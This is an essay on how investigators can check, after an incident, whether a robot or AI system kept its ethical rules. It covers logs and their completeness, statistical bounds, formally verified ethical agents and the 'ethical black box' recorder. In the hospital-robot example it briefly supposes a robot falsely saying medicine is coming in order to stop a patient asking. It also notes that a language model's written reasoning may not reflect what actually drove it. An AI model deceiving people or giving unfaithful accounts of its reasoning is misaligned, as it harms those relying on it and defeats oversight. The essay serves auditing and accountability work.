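# Proving after an incident that an AI system or robot acted ethically: logs, preserved evidence, reporting duties and their limits

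## What a proof after the fact has to show

Delivery robots, driverless cars, credit-scoring models and software agents (AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps) make decisions that nobody approves individually. Many of them run under an ethical schema, a set of rules or priorities that their makers wrote down in advance, such as keeping out of certain places, handing control to a person in certain circumstances, or treating customers alike. When such a system contributes to harm, its maker or operator may say that it followed its schema. An outsider who wants to check this mostly has to rely on a log, a time-ordered record of what the system sensed, computed and did.

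A published policy does not prove that an AI system acted ethically. According to an opinion piece from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, review boards and lists of principles "express intent, not proof". In its example, an office assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay for an employee who had no right to see the figures. If the company kept only the question and the answer, nobody can tell what data the assistant retrieved or whether an access check ran. The piece recommends recording who made the request, what data the system used and with what authority, which controls were in force, and which version of the model and data was live at the time. This list suits a failure of access control, but it is too short to support a claim about ethics because it assumes that the rules are clear and the record is accurate.

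### Five claims in one

"The system followed its ethical schema" bundles together five claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The schema existed in a fixed form before the incident, and it is precise enough that two competent people would agree on whether a given act breaks it.
2. The record is authentic: nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. This property is integrity.
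3. The record is complete: every event that bears on the rules is in it.
4. The acts in the record satisfy the rules.
5. Where a rule concerns motives, the system's reasons were the ones that the rule requires.

A proof after the fact needs a fixed, precise schema, a requirement people tend to skip. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. It matters that the standards are predefined because someone who writes them after the event can make them fit whatever happened.

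Proving that a log has not been altered does not prove that it is complete. Suppose a robot writes 1,000 log entries in a week, and a hash chain (in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before) shows that nobody has edited any of them. If the robot's software froze for ten minutes on Wednesday and recorded nothing, the chain would still be intact. Cryptography can protect only the entries that reached the log. To check completeness, an investigator generally needs a second source to compare with the log, such as door sensors or a corridor camera. Gaps are not random, since the fault that causes the harm may well also stop the recording.

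### A delivery robot with four rules

In an invented case, a hospital runs a robot that carries meals, linen and medicines to patients' rooms. Its schema has four rules: never enter a room without consent, raise an alarm within 60 seconds of a fall, serve patients without discrimination, and never deceive.

A single log entry can refute the claim that the robot kept the consent rule, for example if it records that the robot asked at the door of room 12, the patient said no, and the robot went in. If the log contains the entry into room 12 but no consent, either the robot broke the rule or its microphone missed a quiet "come in". So refuting the claim can require a complete log, and confirming it always does, because the hospital has to match every door crossing in the period with a consent, and one unlogged crossing would invalidate the result. The schema also has to define consent. A sleeping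 patient gives none, a form signed at admission might count, and a visitor's nod probably shouldn't.

A robot breaks the alarm rule by failing to act, which leaves no log entry. If it doesn't notice a fall, its log shows no fall and no alarm, just as it would on a quiet afternoon. Clinical studies have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such studies, advises them to check how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports "zero events". The hospital therefore needs the time of the fall from a source other than the robot, such as a floor sensor or a nurse's note, and clocks that agree to within a few seconds. It should also have decided beforehand whether the 60 seconds run from the fall or from the robot's detection of it.

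A single delivery is not enough to show whether the fairness rule was followed. If a patient waited 40 minutes for a blanket, whether that was discrimination depends on how long other patients waited. *Fairify* (2022), a work on verifying neural networks, uses a common definition of individual fairness, under which two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, must get the same result. Two patients who match that closely are rare on a hospital ward. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser condition, in which any two inputs within a set distance of each other must lead to outputs within a set distance of each other. Somebody has to choose both distances, and that choice belongs in the schema too.

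To show that a robot followed the honesty rule, the evidence has to include what information the robot held when it spoke and why it produced those words. Suppose it tells a patient that her medicine is on its way, and it isn't. Comparing the log with the pharmacy's records shows that the statement was false, but not whether the robot deceived her. The statement was a mistake if the robot's stock data was an hour out of date, but it was deception if the data was correct and the robot said it to stop her asking. A true statement can also deceive if the speaker chooses it to mislead. When a language model composes the robot's speech, its written reasoning may seem to explain why it produced the words, but experiments are needed to test whether that reasoning matches what actually produced them.

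### What one run can show

Computer scientists have an exact version of the difference between the consent rule and the fairness rule. They treat one execution of a system as a sequence of states, called a trace, and a property as a set of acceptable traces. Informally, as Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put it, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen. Their formal definition adds that whenever an execution breaks the property, some finite opening stretch of it is already beyond repair, whatever follows. So there is an identifiable point at which the violation occurs, and a finite record that reaches this point is enough to refute the claim. ("Safety" here is a technical word. The bad thing need not be dangerous.)

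A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite record can show that it was violated. If the hospital had written only that the robot will raise an alarm after a fall, it could insist an hour later that the alarm was still coming. The 60-second limit makes the rule a safety property, so one late alarm is enough to show that the robot broke it.

Some requirements cannot be checked on a single trace. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of a system's runs, or formally, a set of sets of traces. They class access control, which is close to the consent rule, as an ordinary safety property. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a delay in one run is acceptable depends on the delays in the others. The fairness rule is also a hyperproperty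 if each delivery counts as a run. *CertiFair* (2022) makes the same point about neural networks, where a counterexample to individual fairness is a pair of inputs and so cannot be found by checking inputs one at a time.

Clarkson and Schneider also sort hyperproperties by how many runs it takes to refute them. Two deliveries can refute individual fairness. A finite log can make it statistically implausible that two ethnic groups have equal average waits, but it can't strictly refute the claim, because enough later deliveries could bring the averages level.

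A monitor for a rule about single runs can typically discard each run once it has checked it. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for a hyperproperty has to keep the runs it has seen and recheck the set as it grows. Gupta and colleagues built a tool for monitoring individual fairness that stores every past decision and, when a new one clashes with an old one, returns the clashing cases for a person to examine. They also prove that one clashing pair in the log shows that the model is not fair across all possible inputs, but that a log without such pairs does not show that the model is fair. A hospital that deletes delivery records after 30 days can still answer questions about last month's door crossings, but it may have deleted one of the two records that together would settle a discrimination complaint.

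The hospital could avoid this by rewriting the rule as "serve requests in the order they arrive". First-come-first-served is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property, and a single delivery out of order would show that the robot broke it. But it is a bad rule for a hospital, since the robot would have to deliver a blanket before insulin if the blanket request came in first.

### What a clean sample leaves open

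Suppose the hospital cannot review every decision, so an auditor draws *n* of them at random and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean decisions, the bound is about 1%, which would mean two violations a day for a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this formula, valid for *n* above 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed zero complications in their own series of operations.

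An auditor can set a tighter limit on the number of violations when sampling from a closed set of past decisions. If the auditor checks 300 of 1,000 logged decisions and finds no violations, there could still be up to eight among the rest, at the 95% confidence level. If 900 are checked and clean, the limit falls to one, and if all 1,000 are, it falls to zero. But these limits cover only decisions that are in the log. If ten more decisions were never logged, all ten could be violations, which is again a rate of about 1%, and checking more log entries can't reduce it.

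The bound also assumes that the auditor fixed *n* in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with testers who stop once the results look good enough. Their sample size then depends on the results, so they need a bound that holds at every point where they might have stopped. A hospital that searches its records and then offers a clean stretch of 300 deliveries has a related problem, and 3/*n* does not apply to that stretch.

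Clean samples provide very little evidence about rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, Kaur (2026) examines how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 are still 0.77 times what they were before. By the same mathematics, one violation in 520 trials favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by a factor of nearly seven, because about five violations would be expected at 1%. A single violation therefore proves that a rule allowing none was broken, but it can count in the maker's favour if the rule tolerates some rate of error.

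Someone therefore has to say which sort of rule it is. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision that an authority must make before any testing, and compares it to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Once the rate is set, the required sample size can be calculated. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the aviation figure from a clean record alone would take three billion flight hours.

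Comparisons between groups need large samples too. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that estimate how differently a decision-maker treats two groups, with an error margin that shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose the robot reaches 90% of one group's patients within ten minutes and 86% of another's. With 400 deliveries to each group, the ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which includes zero. With 4,000 each, it runs from 2.6 to 5.4. An investigator with only the smaller log could neither clear the robot nor find against it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows a verdict of Unresolved in its tests of human oversight, alongside Supported and Refuted. A system earns Supported only if it meets every criterion on a conservative bound. I think Unresolved is the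 right verdict for many claims of ethical conduct.

### Compliance and ethics

All of this concerns compliance. Even a perfect log cannot prove that the robot acted ethically, because the schema it followed may be poor. For example, a robot can satisfy rules that only forbid things by standing in a cupboard all day, since it then enters no rooms, treats all patients alike and deceives nobody.

Or suppose a patient collapses behind a closed door. She can't consent to the robot entering, so it stays in the corridor, and it raises the alarm only after 58 seconds although it detected her fall immediately. Most people would say it behaved badly, even though it kept all four rules. They would approve if it had alerted a nurse immediately and gone in with a defibrillator, which would have broken the consent rule. Anyone arguing that the robot acted ethically in the first case has to defend the rules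 as well as show that the robot followed them. Defending the rules takes moral argument, and the log can provide little support for that.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof depends on who is asking. An accident investigator tries to find the cause. Nobody has a formal burden of proof in that investigation, and it may end without determining the cause. The maker's claim of compliance is one hypothesis among several, although the maker often holds most of the evidence for and against it.

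In dealings with a regulator, the maker can bear the burden of proof even before an incident. Verma and colleagues describe the European Union's scheme for high-risk AI systems, under which the provider must sign a declaration of conformity before putting the system on the market, and in certain cases an independent body examines the documents. They add that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. After an incident, an authority that wants to impose a penalty ordinarily has to prove the breach itself, but it has powers to demand records that a private person lacks.

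In a civil court the injured person ordinarily has to prove that their case is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. In a criminal court the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The maker has to prove that its system followed the schema only if it relies on that as a defence. Even then it may lose, because a court can find a product defective even if it did exactly what its maker specified. Because the maker usually holds the logs, the outcome depends a good deal on whether the court can order it to hand them over, and on what the court may infer if they are gone. Neither standard corresponds to the 95% bound. A patient who sues over room 12 has to show what happened at one door on one night, and the hospital's evidence that the robot breaks the rule at fewer than 1% of doors does little to establish that.

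## Robots with written ethical rules

Whether a machine followed its ethical rules is easiest to check when the rules are part of its program. An investigator can then read the rules, rerun them on the logged inputs and check whether they produce the same action. A few roboticists have built such machines, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how some of them select actions.

### A veto on lethal force

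Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots and named it after the device that regulates a steam engine. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. According to Communications of the ACM, it checks whether a human-written obligation requires the robot to engage the target and whether any active prohibition forbids it.

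Arkin's team stored each rule as a short entry called a constraint. The entry lists the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the laws of war or in the mission's rules of engagement, a description in plain English and a logical formula. One prohibition applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Changing a constraint that comes from the laws of war requires two-key permission.

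When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first turns the sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if the formula for any of them is true. If no prohibition applies, it checks for an obligation to attack and blocks the attack if there is none. Finally, it searches for a combination of weapon and release point that breaks no prohibition and keeps the expected collateral damage within a limit, which is higher for more important targets.

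The team tried this on a simulated aircraft. The governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. When a convoy stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports to the planning software and the operator which constraint blocked it. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, manages human overrides and has the operator accept responsibility for them. If someone keeps these messages, an investigator can find out which rule stopped the attack and whether a person overrode it. But the information the governor uses is no more accurate than the sensors. If the software mistook a wedding party for a group of soldiers, the record would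 show a lawful attack. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in war.

### Simulating each action first

A veto can't make a robot help someone. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted a robot that would, and *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the "consequence engine" he and his colleagues built for it. The engine simulates each action open to the robot, predicts what will happen to the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger to each. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

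| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot must choose an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it must choose the action least dangerous for the person. Here it should move ahead and to the right and risk a collision.

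The trials used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One of them, A, had a consequence engine, and others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and twice a second the engine simulated about 30 possible actions ten seconds ahead. On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When one "person" headed for the hole, A got close enough every time to make that robot swerve away.

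The team then sent two "people" towards the hole from equal distances, in 33 runs. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%, so in roughly 14 runs it saved neither. In one such run the engine favoured neither person, and A tried to reach both until it was too late for either. It did better in other runs largely because of noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-break, but decided against it because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. In the blog post *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) wrote that the team did not claim the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist might accept.

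In the failed runs, if the two rescues scored equally, A complied with the written rule each time it moved towards either person. An investigator could find a log of compliant choices that ended with both people in the hole, because the rule covers single choices and doesn't require the robot to stick to one long enough to complete a rescue. The program also differed from the published rule by adding up weighted scores and taking the action with the best total, so anyone checking A's compliance would need the weights as well as the rule.

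### Proving that the least bad option wins

Trials cover only the situations tested. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, instead used model checking, in which a tool explores every possible execution of a program, or of a model of it, and checks whether a logical statement holds in all of them. Their tool, AJPF, works on agents whose code contains explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so it can test statements about what an agent believes when it makes a choice.

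In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine for this tool. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that they replaced the numerical scoring of actions with logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. The new version needs a ranking of the actors and a severity score for each outcome. For the top-ranked actor *h*, it adds up the severities that each action *a* would cause, giving *S*ₕ(*a*), and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then compares the remaining actions in the same way for the next actor, and so on down the ranking. If several actions are left at the end, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

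When the person is ranked first, the totals for the person in the table are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Only "ahead right" remains, so the robot's own safety doesn't affect the result. When the robot is ranked first, its totals are 0, 10, 4 and 0, which leaves "ahead left" and "stand still". The person falls into the hole under both of these actions, so the second step removes neither.

To verify the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a fall or a collision, for the human or for the robot. AJPF explored all 16 possibilities per action, or 65,536 for the four actions together. The team proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole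 only if it predicts that each alternative would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to an agent that selects whole plans under a given ethical policy, and proved that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

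The robot could choose correctly at every step and still fail to keep everyone safe. In the 2015 work, the team also placed the robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, where each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that nobody fell in. Using a second tool that calculates probabilities, they found that one human never fell and the other fell about 72% of the time. The robot always moved first to a far corner, because no human was in visible danger yet and the corner was the nearest safe square to its goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second human. The team notes that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't detect when a seemingly harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options. They attribute the difference between these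 figures and those from the e-puck trials to the crude grid.

### A proof closer to the robot

The 2015 proof covered a rewritten engine in a simplified world. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) extracted their model automatically from the Python code of a working robot. They used Asimov's three laws of robotics as its ethical rules, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. They chose the laws because they are simple and well known, without endorsing them. Two NAO humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, walked about a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a safe object and a dangerous one. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and then walked towards it too. The robot stepped in to stop the "human" before obeying the order. A data recorder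 logged the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the results of its comparisons. The paper shows one trial for each of five set-ups and describes each as representative of several trials.

The team then checked a formula for each law. With two tasks to choose from, each check took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about the comparisons, such as that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. Each check then took 64 to 76 hours and covered 1.7 million states.

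Without these assumptions, the program may find no best task and therefore select none. All three formulas have the form "if the robot has selected this task, then...", so a robot that selects nothing satisfies them. The team therefore also had to check that the robot eventually selects a task. This check failed quickly without the assumptions and succeeded in about three days with them.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) argue that three tasks are enough to verify the module, but in their rescue trials the robot chose among five (the two objects and three points at which to intercept the human). The result probably carries over, because the program compares tasks in pairs, but the exhaustive search did not cover that case. The printed formula for the third law also needs checking, because it refers to danger to the human where the accompanying sentence refers to danger to the robot, and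 vice versa. This is probably a misprint, which readers can check against the verification files in a public archive.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

All these proofs concern the robot's choice given its beliefs. In the example with the hole, suppose the robot misjudges the person's direction and predicts that she will walk past. Her predicted danger is then 0 for every action except "ahead right", which would cause a collision. The engine discards "ahead right" to protect her and "ahead" to protect the robot, so the robot stands still or drives to the left while she falls in. The theorem still holds, because the robot never predicted a fall.

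Such mistakes are likely outside a laboratory. Winfield's robot predicted that people would keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The NAO robot predicted that a person would head for whichever object lay closest to their line of travel. Both robots also got their positions from an external tracking system, which a robot in a hospital corridor would probably lack.

Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they add that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". Fisher made the same point in workshop slides, saying that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

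In these agents the logged rule is the one that produced the decision, so the log is valuable evidence where a rule concerns motives. If the delivery robot from the earlier example worked this way, an investigator could look up whether it believed the medicine was on its way when it said so. For a physical accident, though, the proof only narrows the possible causes. Even if the program matches the verified version, the investigator still has to compare the robot's beliefs with an independent record of where everyone was.

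Bremner and colleagues also point to a way of checking the proof's assumptions while the robot is working. Engineers write the assumptions in a formal language, and software turns them into the test environment for the model checker and a monitor for the deployed robot. If the monitor detects a violation, it can react, and the operator knows that the proof no longer applies. A logged warning would also show an investigator when the proof stopped being reliable. But a monitor that depends on the robot's own sensors may miss a person those sensors failed to detect.

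### Whether the ranking is right

The program that put the robot's safety above the person's would also have passed the model checker, as long as the formulas stated that ranking. Dennis and colleagues say in the 2015 paper that somebody else must have decided the priorities before their language is used. The language also can't express some rankings people might want. For example, a robot might reasonably come too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, even though people generally take priority, but a strict order of actors doesn't allow this.

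The thresholds in a robot's rules matter as well as the order of the rules, and they belong in the schema, like the distances in a fairness rule. In the NAO trials, the robot treated two tasks as equally safe for the human if both kept the human beyond a set distance from danger. This distance was 1.5 metres in most trials. For the last trial, the team reduced it to 1 metre so that an additional rule, which favoured arriving early at the meeting point, would work in their small arena. The robot then intercepted the human much closer to the danger.

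Asking the people affected may not be enough to settle the priorities. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution and argue that collecting stakeholders' values does not guarantee a correct system. Another approach is an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) attributes the idea to Anderson and colleagues. The test provides evidence about the ranking, but only for the dilemmas it includes, and another ethicist might have chosen differently.

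### Learned systems

A neural network has no list of beliefs and rules for a model checker to explore. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving a system's high-level decisions to a component with explicit rules. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still follows this advice. It notes that AJPF can check the same code that the agent will run, and that checking it beforehand doesn't slow the robot down. A learned component can still propose plans for the rule-based one to choose from. In Bremner and colleagues' description of the 2016 framework, planning or learning generates new courses of action when something unexpected happens. The proof then covers the choice among the proposed plans, but not the quality of those plans or the accuracy of the predictions about them.

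Other researchers apply formal rules to the learned system itself. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Priya and Rao, who express ethical requirements in a logic of obligation and time. They used automated theorem proving to evaluate this approach on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. *Formal Raising* itself proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with a priority structure that users can configure and explanations of how each conflict was resolved.

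## The ethical black box: a data recorder for robots

In the NAO trials, Bremner's team knew which rule the robot had applied because they had given it a data recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry one. Their device, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

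Winfield's team has since explained that the box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one, so it need not record anything about ethics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), however, proposed using it to log the internal states of a robot's ethical governor in the moments before an accident. This approach suits robots whose rules are part of the program.

### The argument from aviation

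Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915, 43 years earlier, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) in *Robot Accident Investigation*. The recorder gave investigators another source to compare with interviews, maintenance documents and company policies. In the view of Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, robot safety likewise depends on investigations that use the black box, which achieves little on its own.

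Air accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and leave blame to others. Winfield and colleagues cite European rules under which investigators may use the information they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. This restriction encourages witnesses to talk openly.

The aviation model therefore only partly fits the 2017 proposal, because Winfield and Jirotka also wanted the box to help establish accountability. If robot investigations followed the European rule, an injured patient could not use the investigators' findings to sue the maker, and the maker would have trouble using them to clear itself. But if both sides could use the data in court, makers would have a reason to record as little as they can.

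### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents draft 0.1 of an open standard, which anybody can read and implement free of charge, for a data recorder for social robots. These are robots that work among people and interact with them. The recorder is software that runs either inside the robot's controller or separately, over a network connection. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

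The recorder holds three types of record. Each has a size, a date, a time and a checksum, along with these fields:

| Type of record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data (one record) | Robot's name; manufacturer; name and contact details of the person responsible; recorder's name and version | Robot's version; serial number; operator |
| Data data (one record) | Number of records stored; where the next one goes; date and time of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
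| Robot data (many records) | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor positions, demanded and actual; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors; gyroscope and accelerometer; sound clips; camera stills; text of commands and replies; decision code and reason; WiFi status; manufacturer's own fields |

The recorder logs both demanded and actual motor positions so that an investigator can distinguish a robot that was never told to stop from one whose brakes failed. It also logs both the robot's time and its own, in case they differ.

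By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and it might store a camera image every ten seconds. It records commands and replies when they occur. Once its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records, so it will eventually overwrite the records of an accident if nobody switches the robot off afterwards.

Almost everything an investigator would want is optional in the draft. A manufacturer could comply with records that contain only their size, the times and a checksum. The serial number is optional too, so a hospital with five identical robots might not be able to tell which one a log came from. In the 2020 paper, the box was expected to record the robot's position, but the draft has no field for that or for the rules the robot was running, although a manufacturer could add its own field for either. The manufacturer also decides what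 each decision code means, so an investigator needs proof that the list of codes existed before the accident.

The checksum is a short number computed from the contents of a record. It reveals accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing memory card, but offers little protection against a dishonest operator. The draft calls for a non-cryptographic function, so anyone who alters a record can easily compute a new checksum to match. Each checksum also covers only its own record, so someone could delete a record and leave the others valid, whereas a hash chain would reveal the deletion. The draft leaves the exact function undecided, and the checksum sizes it gives are inconsistent. A 64-bit result needs 16 hexadecimal characters, but the field has room for eight, and a summary table allows only four.

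The order of events can be unclear even in a log that no one has falsified. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command has a timestamp about eleven seconds earlier than the record before it. This is probably a copying error, because a previous "Halt" command has the same timestamp. In a real log, an investigator would have to decide whether to rely on the timestamps or the order of the records.

### Five records from a hospital corridor

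Suppose the hospital's delivery robot carries such a recorder, and a patient in room 12 complains that it came in without her consent. The recorder contains these five robot data records, shown here without their dates, sizes and checksums:

| Record | Recorder's clock | Robot's clock | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:10.0 | 14:05:07.0 | Text reply: "May I come in?" |
| 2 | 14:05:12.0 | 14:05:09.0 | Left wheel 0°, right wheel 0° |
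| 3 | 14:05:13.4 | 14:05:10.4 | Text command: "come in" |
| 4 | 14:05:14.0 | 14:05:11.0 | Left wheel 0°, right wheel 0°; decision 0031: consent given |
| 5 | 14:05:20.0 | 14:05:17.0 | Left wheel 540°, right wheel 540°; WiFi disconnected |

If the records are authentic, an investigator can infer that the robot asked for permission, that its speech recogniser produced the words "come in", and that the robot moved only afterwards. Each wheel turned one and a half times, so if the wheels are 20 cm across and didn't slip, the robot travelled about 94 cm. Whether that took it through the door depends on where it started, which the investigator has to learn from a door sensor or a witness. The robot's clock was three seconds behind the recorder's, and somebody has to check both against the hospital's clock before comparing the recorded times with other evidence.

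The log doesn't show who spoke. The words might have come from the patient, a visitor or the television. The patient might also have said "don't come in", and the recogniser might have dropped the first word. A sound clip could settle this, but the recorder stored none. Two of the regular records between 14:05:14 and 14:05:20 are also missing, so the log doesn't show what happened in those seconds, including whether the patient shouted "stop". The WiFi failure may explain the gap if the recorder was connected to the robot over the network.

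"Consent given" might also mean several things. It could be the condition that triggered a rule-based robot's decision, or a label that a programmer made another robot record whenever it entered a room.

### The test recorders

Winfield and Jirotka led RoboTIPS, a five-year project that began in 2019, to build and test such recorders. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes coding one for the e-puck, the small wheeled robot from his rescue trials. The recorder stored the robot's type and serial number, the values of two motors and eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. He suggested adding a parameter and a reason, as in "turn left, 40 degrees, avoid obstacle right".

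Most of the code would work for any robot, but for each model engineers had to write the list of fields and the function that fetches the data. On the e-puck, that function would probably request the data over WiFi from a program on the robot. A recorder like this stores only what the robot's own software sends it. The project also built a recorder for the MIRO robot (Winfield, 2022, *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*).

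### The fall in the kitchen

The team then staged accidents with volunteers and asked investigators to explain them. The first used Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, as an assisted-living robot. In the story, a neighbour finds an elderly person on the kitchen floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wanders about.

In a pilot in April 2022, five researchers from the Bristol lab played the resident, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Only the resident's actor knew the whole plot. Two researchers from Oxford inspected the robot and the scene, studied the recorder's data and interviewed all five characters. Winfield reports that they correctly deduced the robot's role, although the testimony was not always reliable. He withheld the details because he planned to repeat the exercise with new volunteers. An expert in accident investigation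 and an expert in robot safety investigated the full run in July. RoboTIPS reported that they also deduced the robot's role correctly.

The 2020 paper works through a fictional version of this accident, in which the resident is called Rose. The recorder contains no entry for a fall, but it shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub over the previous 24 hours, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

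The witnesses supply much of the explanation. Rose, who hadn't put on her alarm bracelet, says she had climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard. The paramedics judge that she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. An investigator could have found the faulty readings from the log alone, but not the disinfectant.

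The fictional team links these facts in a graph, where one event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, and that the design relied too heavily on the hub, since even the bracelet sent its signal through it. It recommends adding a backup connection and messaging an engineer instead of Rose when the WiFi fails.

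This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the same people invented the evidence and the answer. It also doesn't explain how the team could find that the connection failures coincided with the fall, when the robot missed the fall and the recorder had no entry for it.

The July run is not a strong test either. Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led the investigations of all three staged accidents, according to Winfield (2024) in *New paper*. He had co-written the 2020 paper, so he already knew one solution to Rose's case. The staged version may have had a different cause, but an investigator who had never seen the story would have provided better evidence.

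### A robot dog and an exoskeleton

In June 2023 the team staged an investigation into psychological harm. In the scenario, a girl had become so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team did not stage the incident itself, for ethical and practical reasons. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour from testimony and the recorder's data. A recorder can show how such a toy behaved, but somebody who knows the child has to describe how it affected her.

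The third accident has the fullest published account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, and Paul denies it. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but his manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

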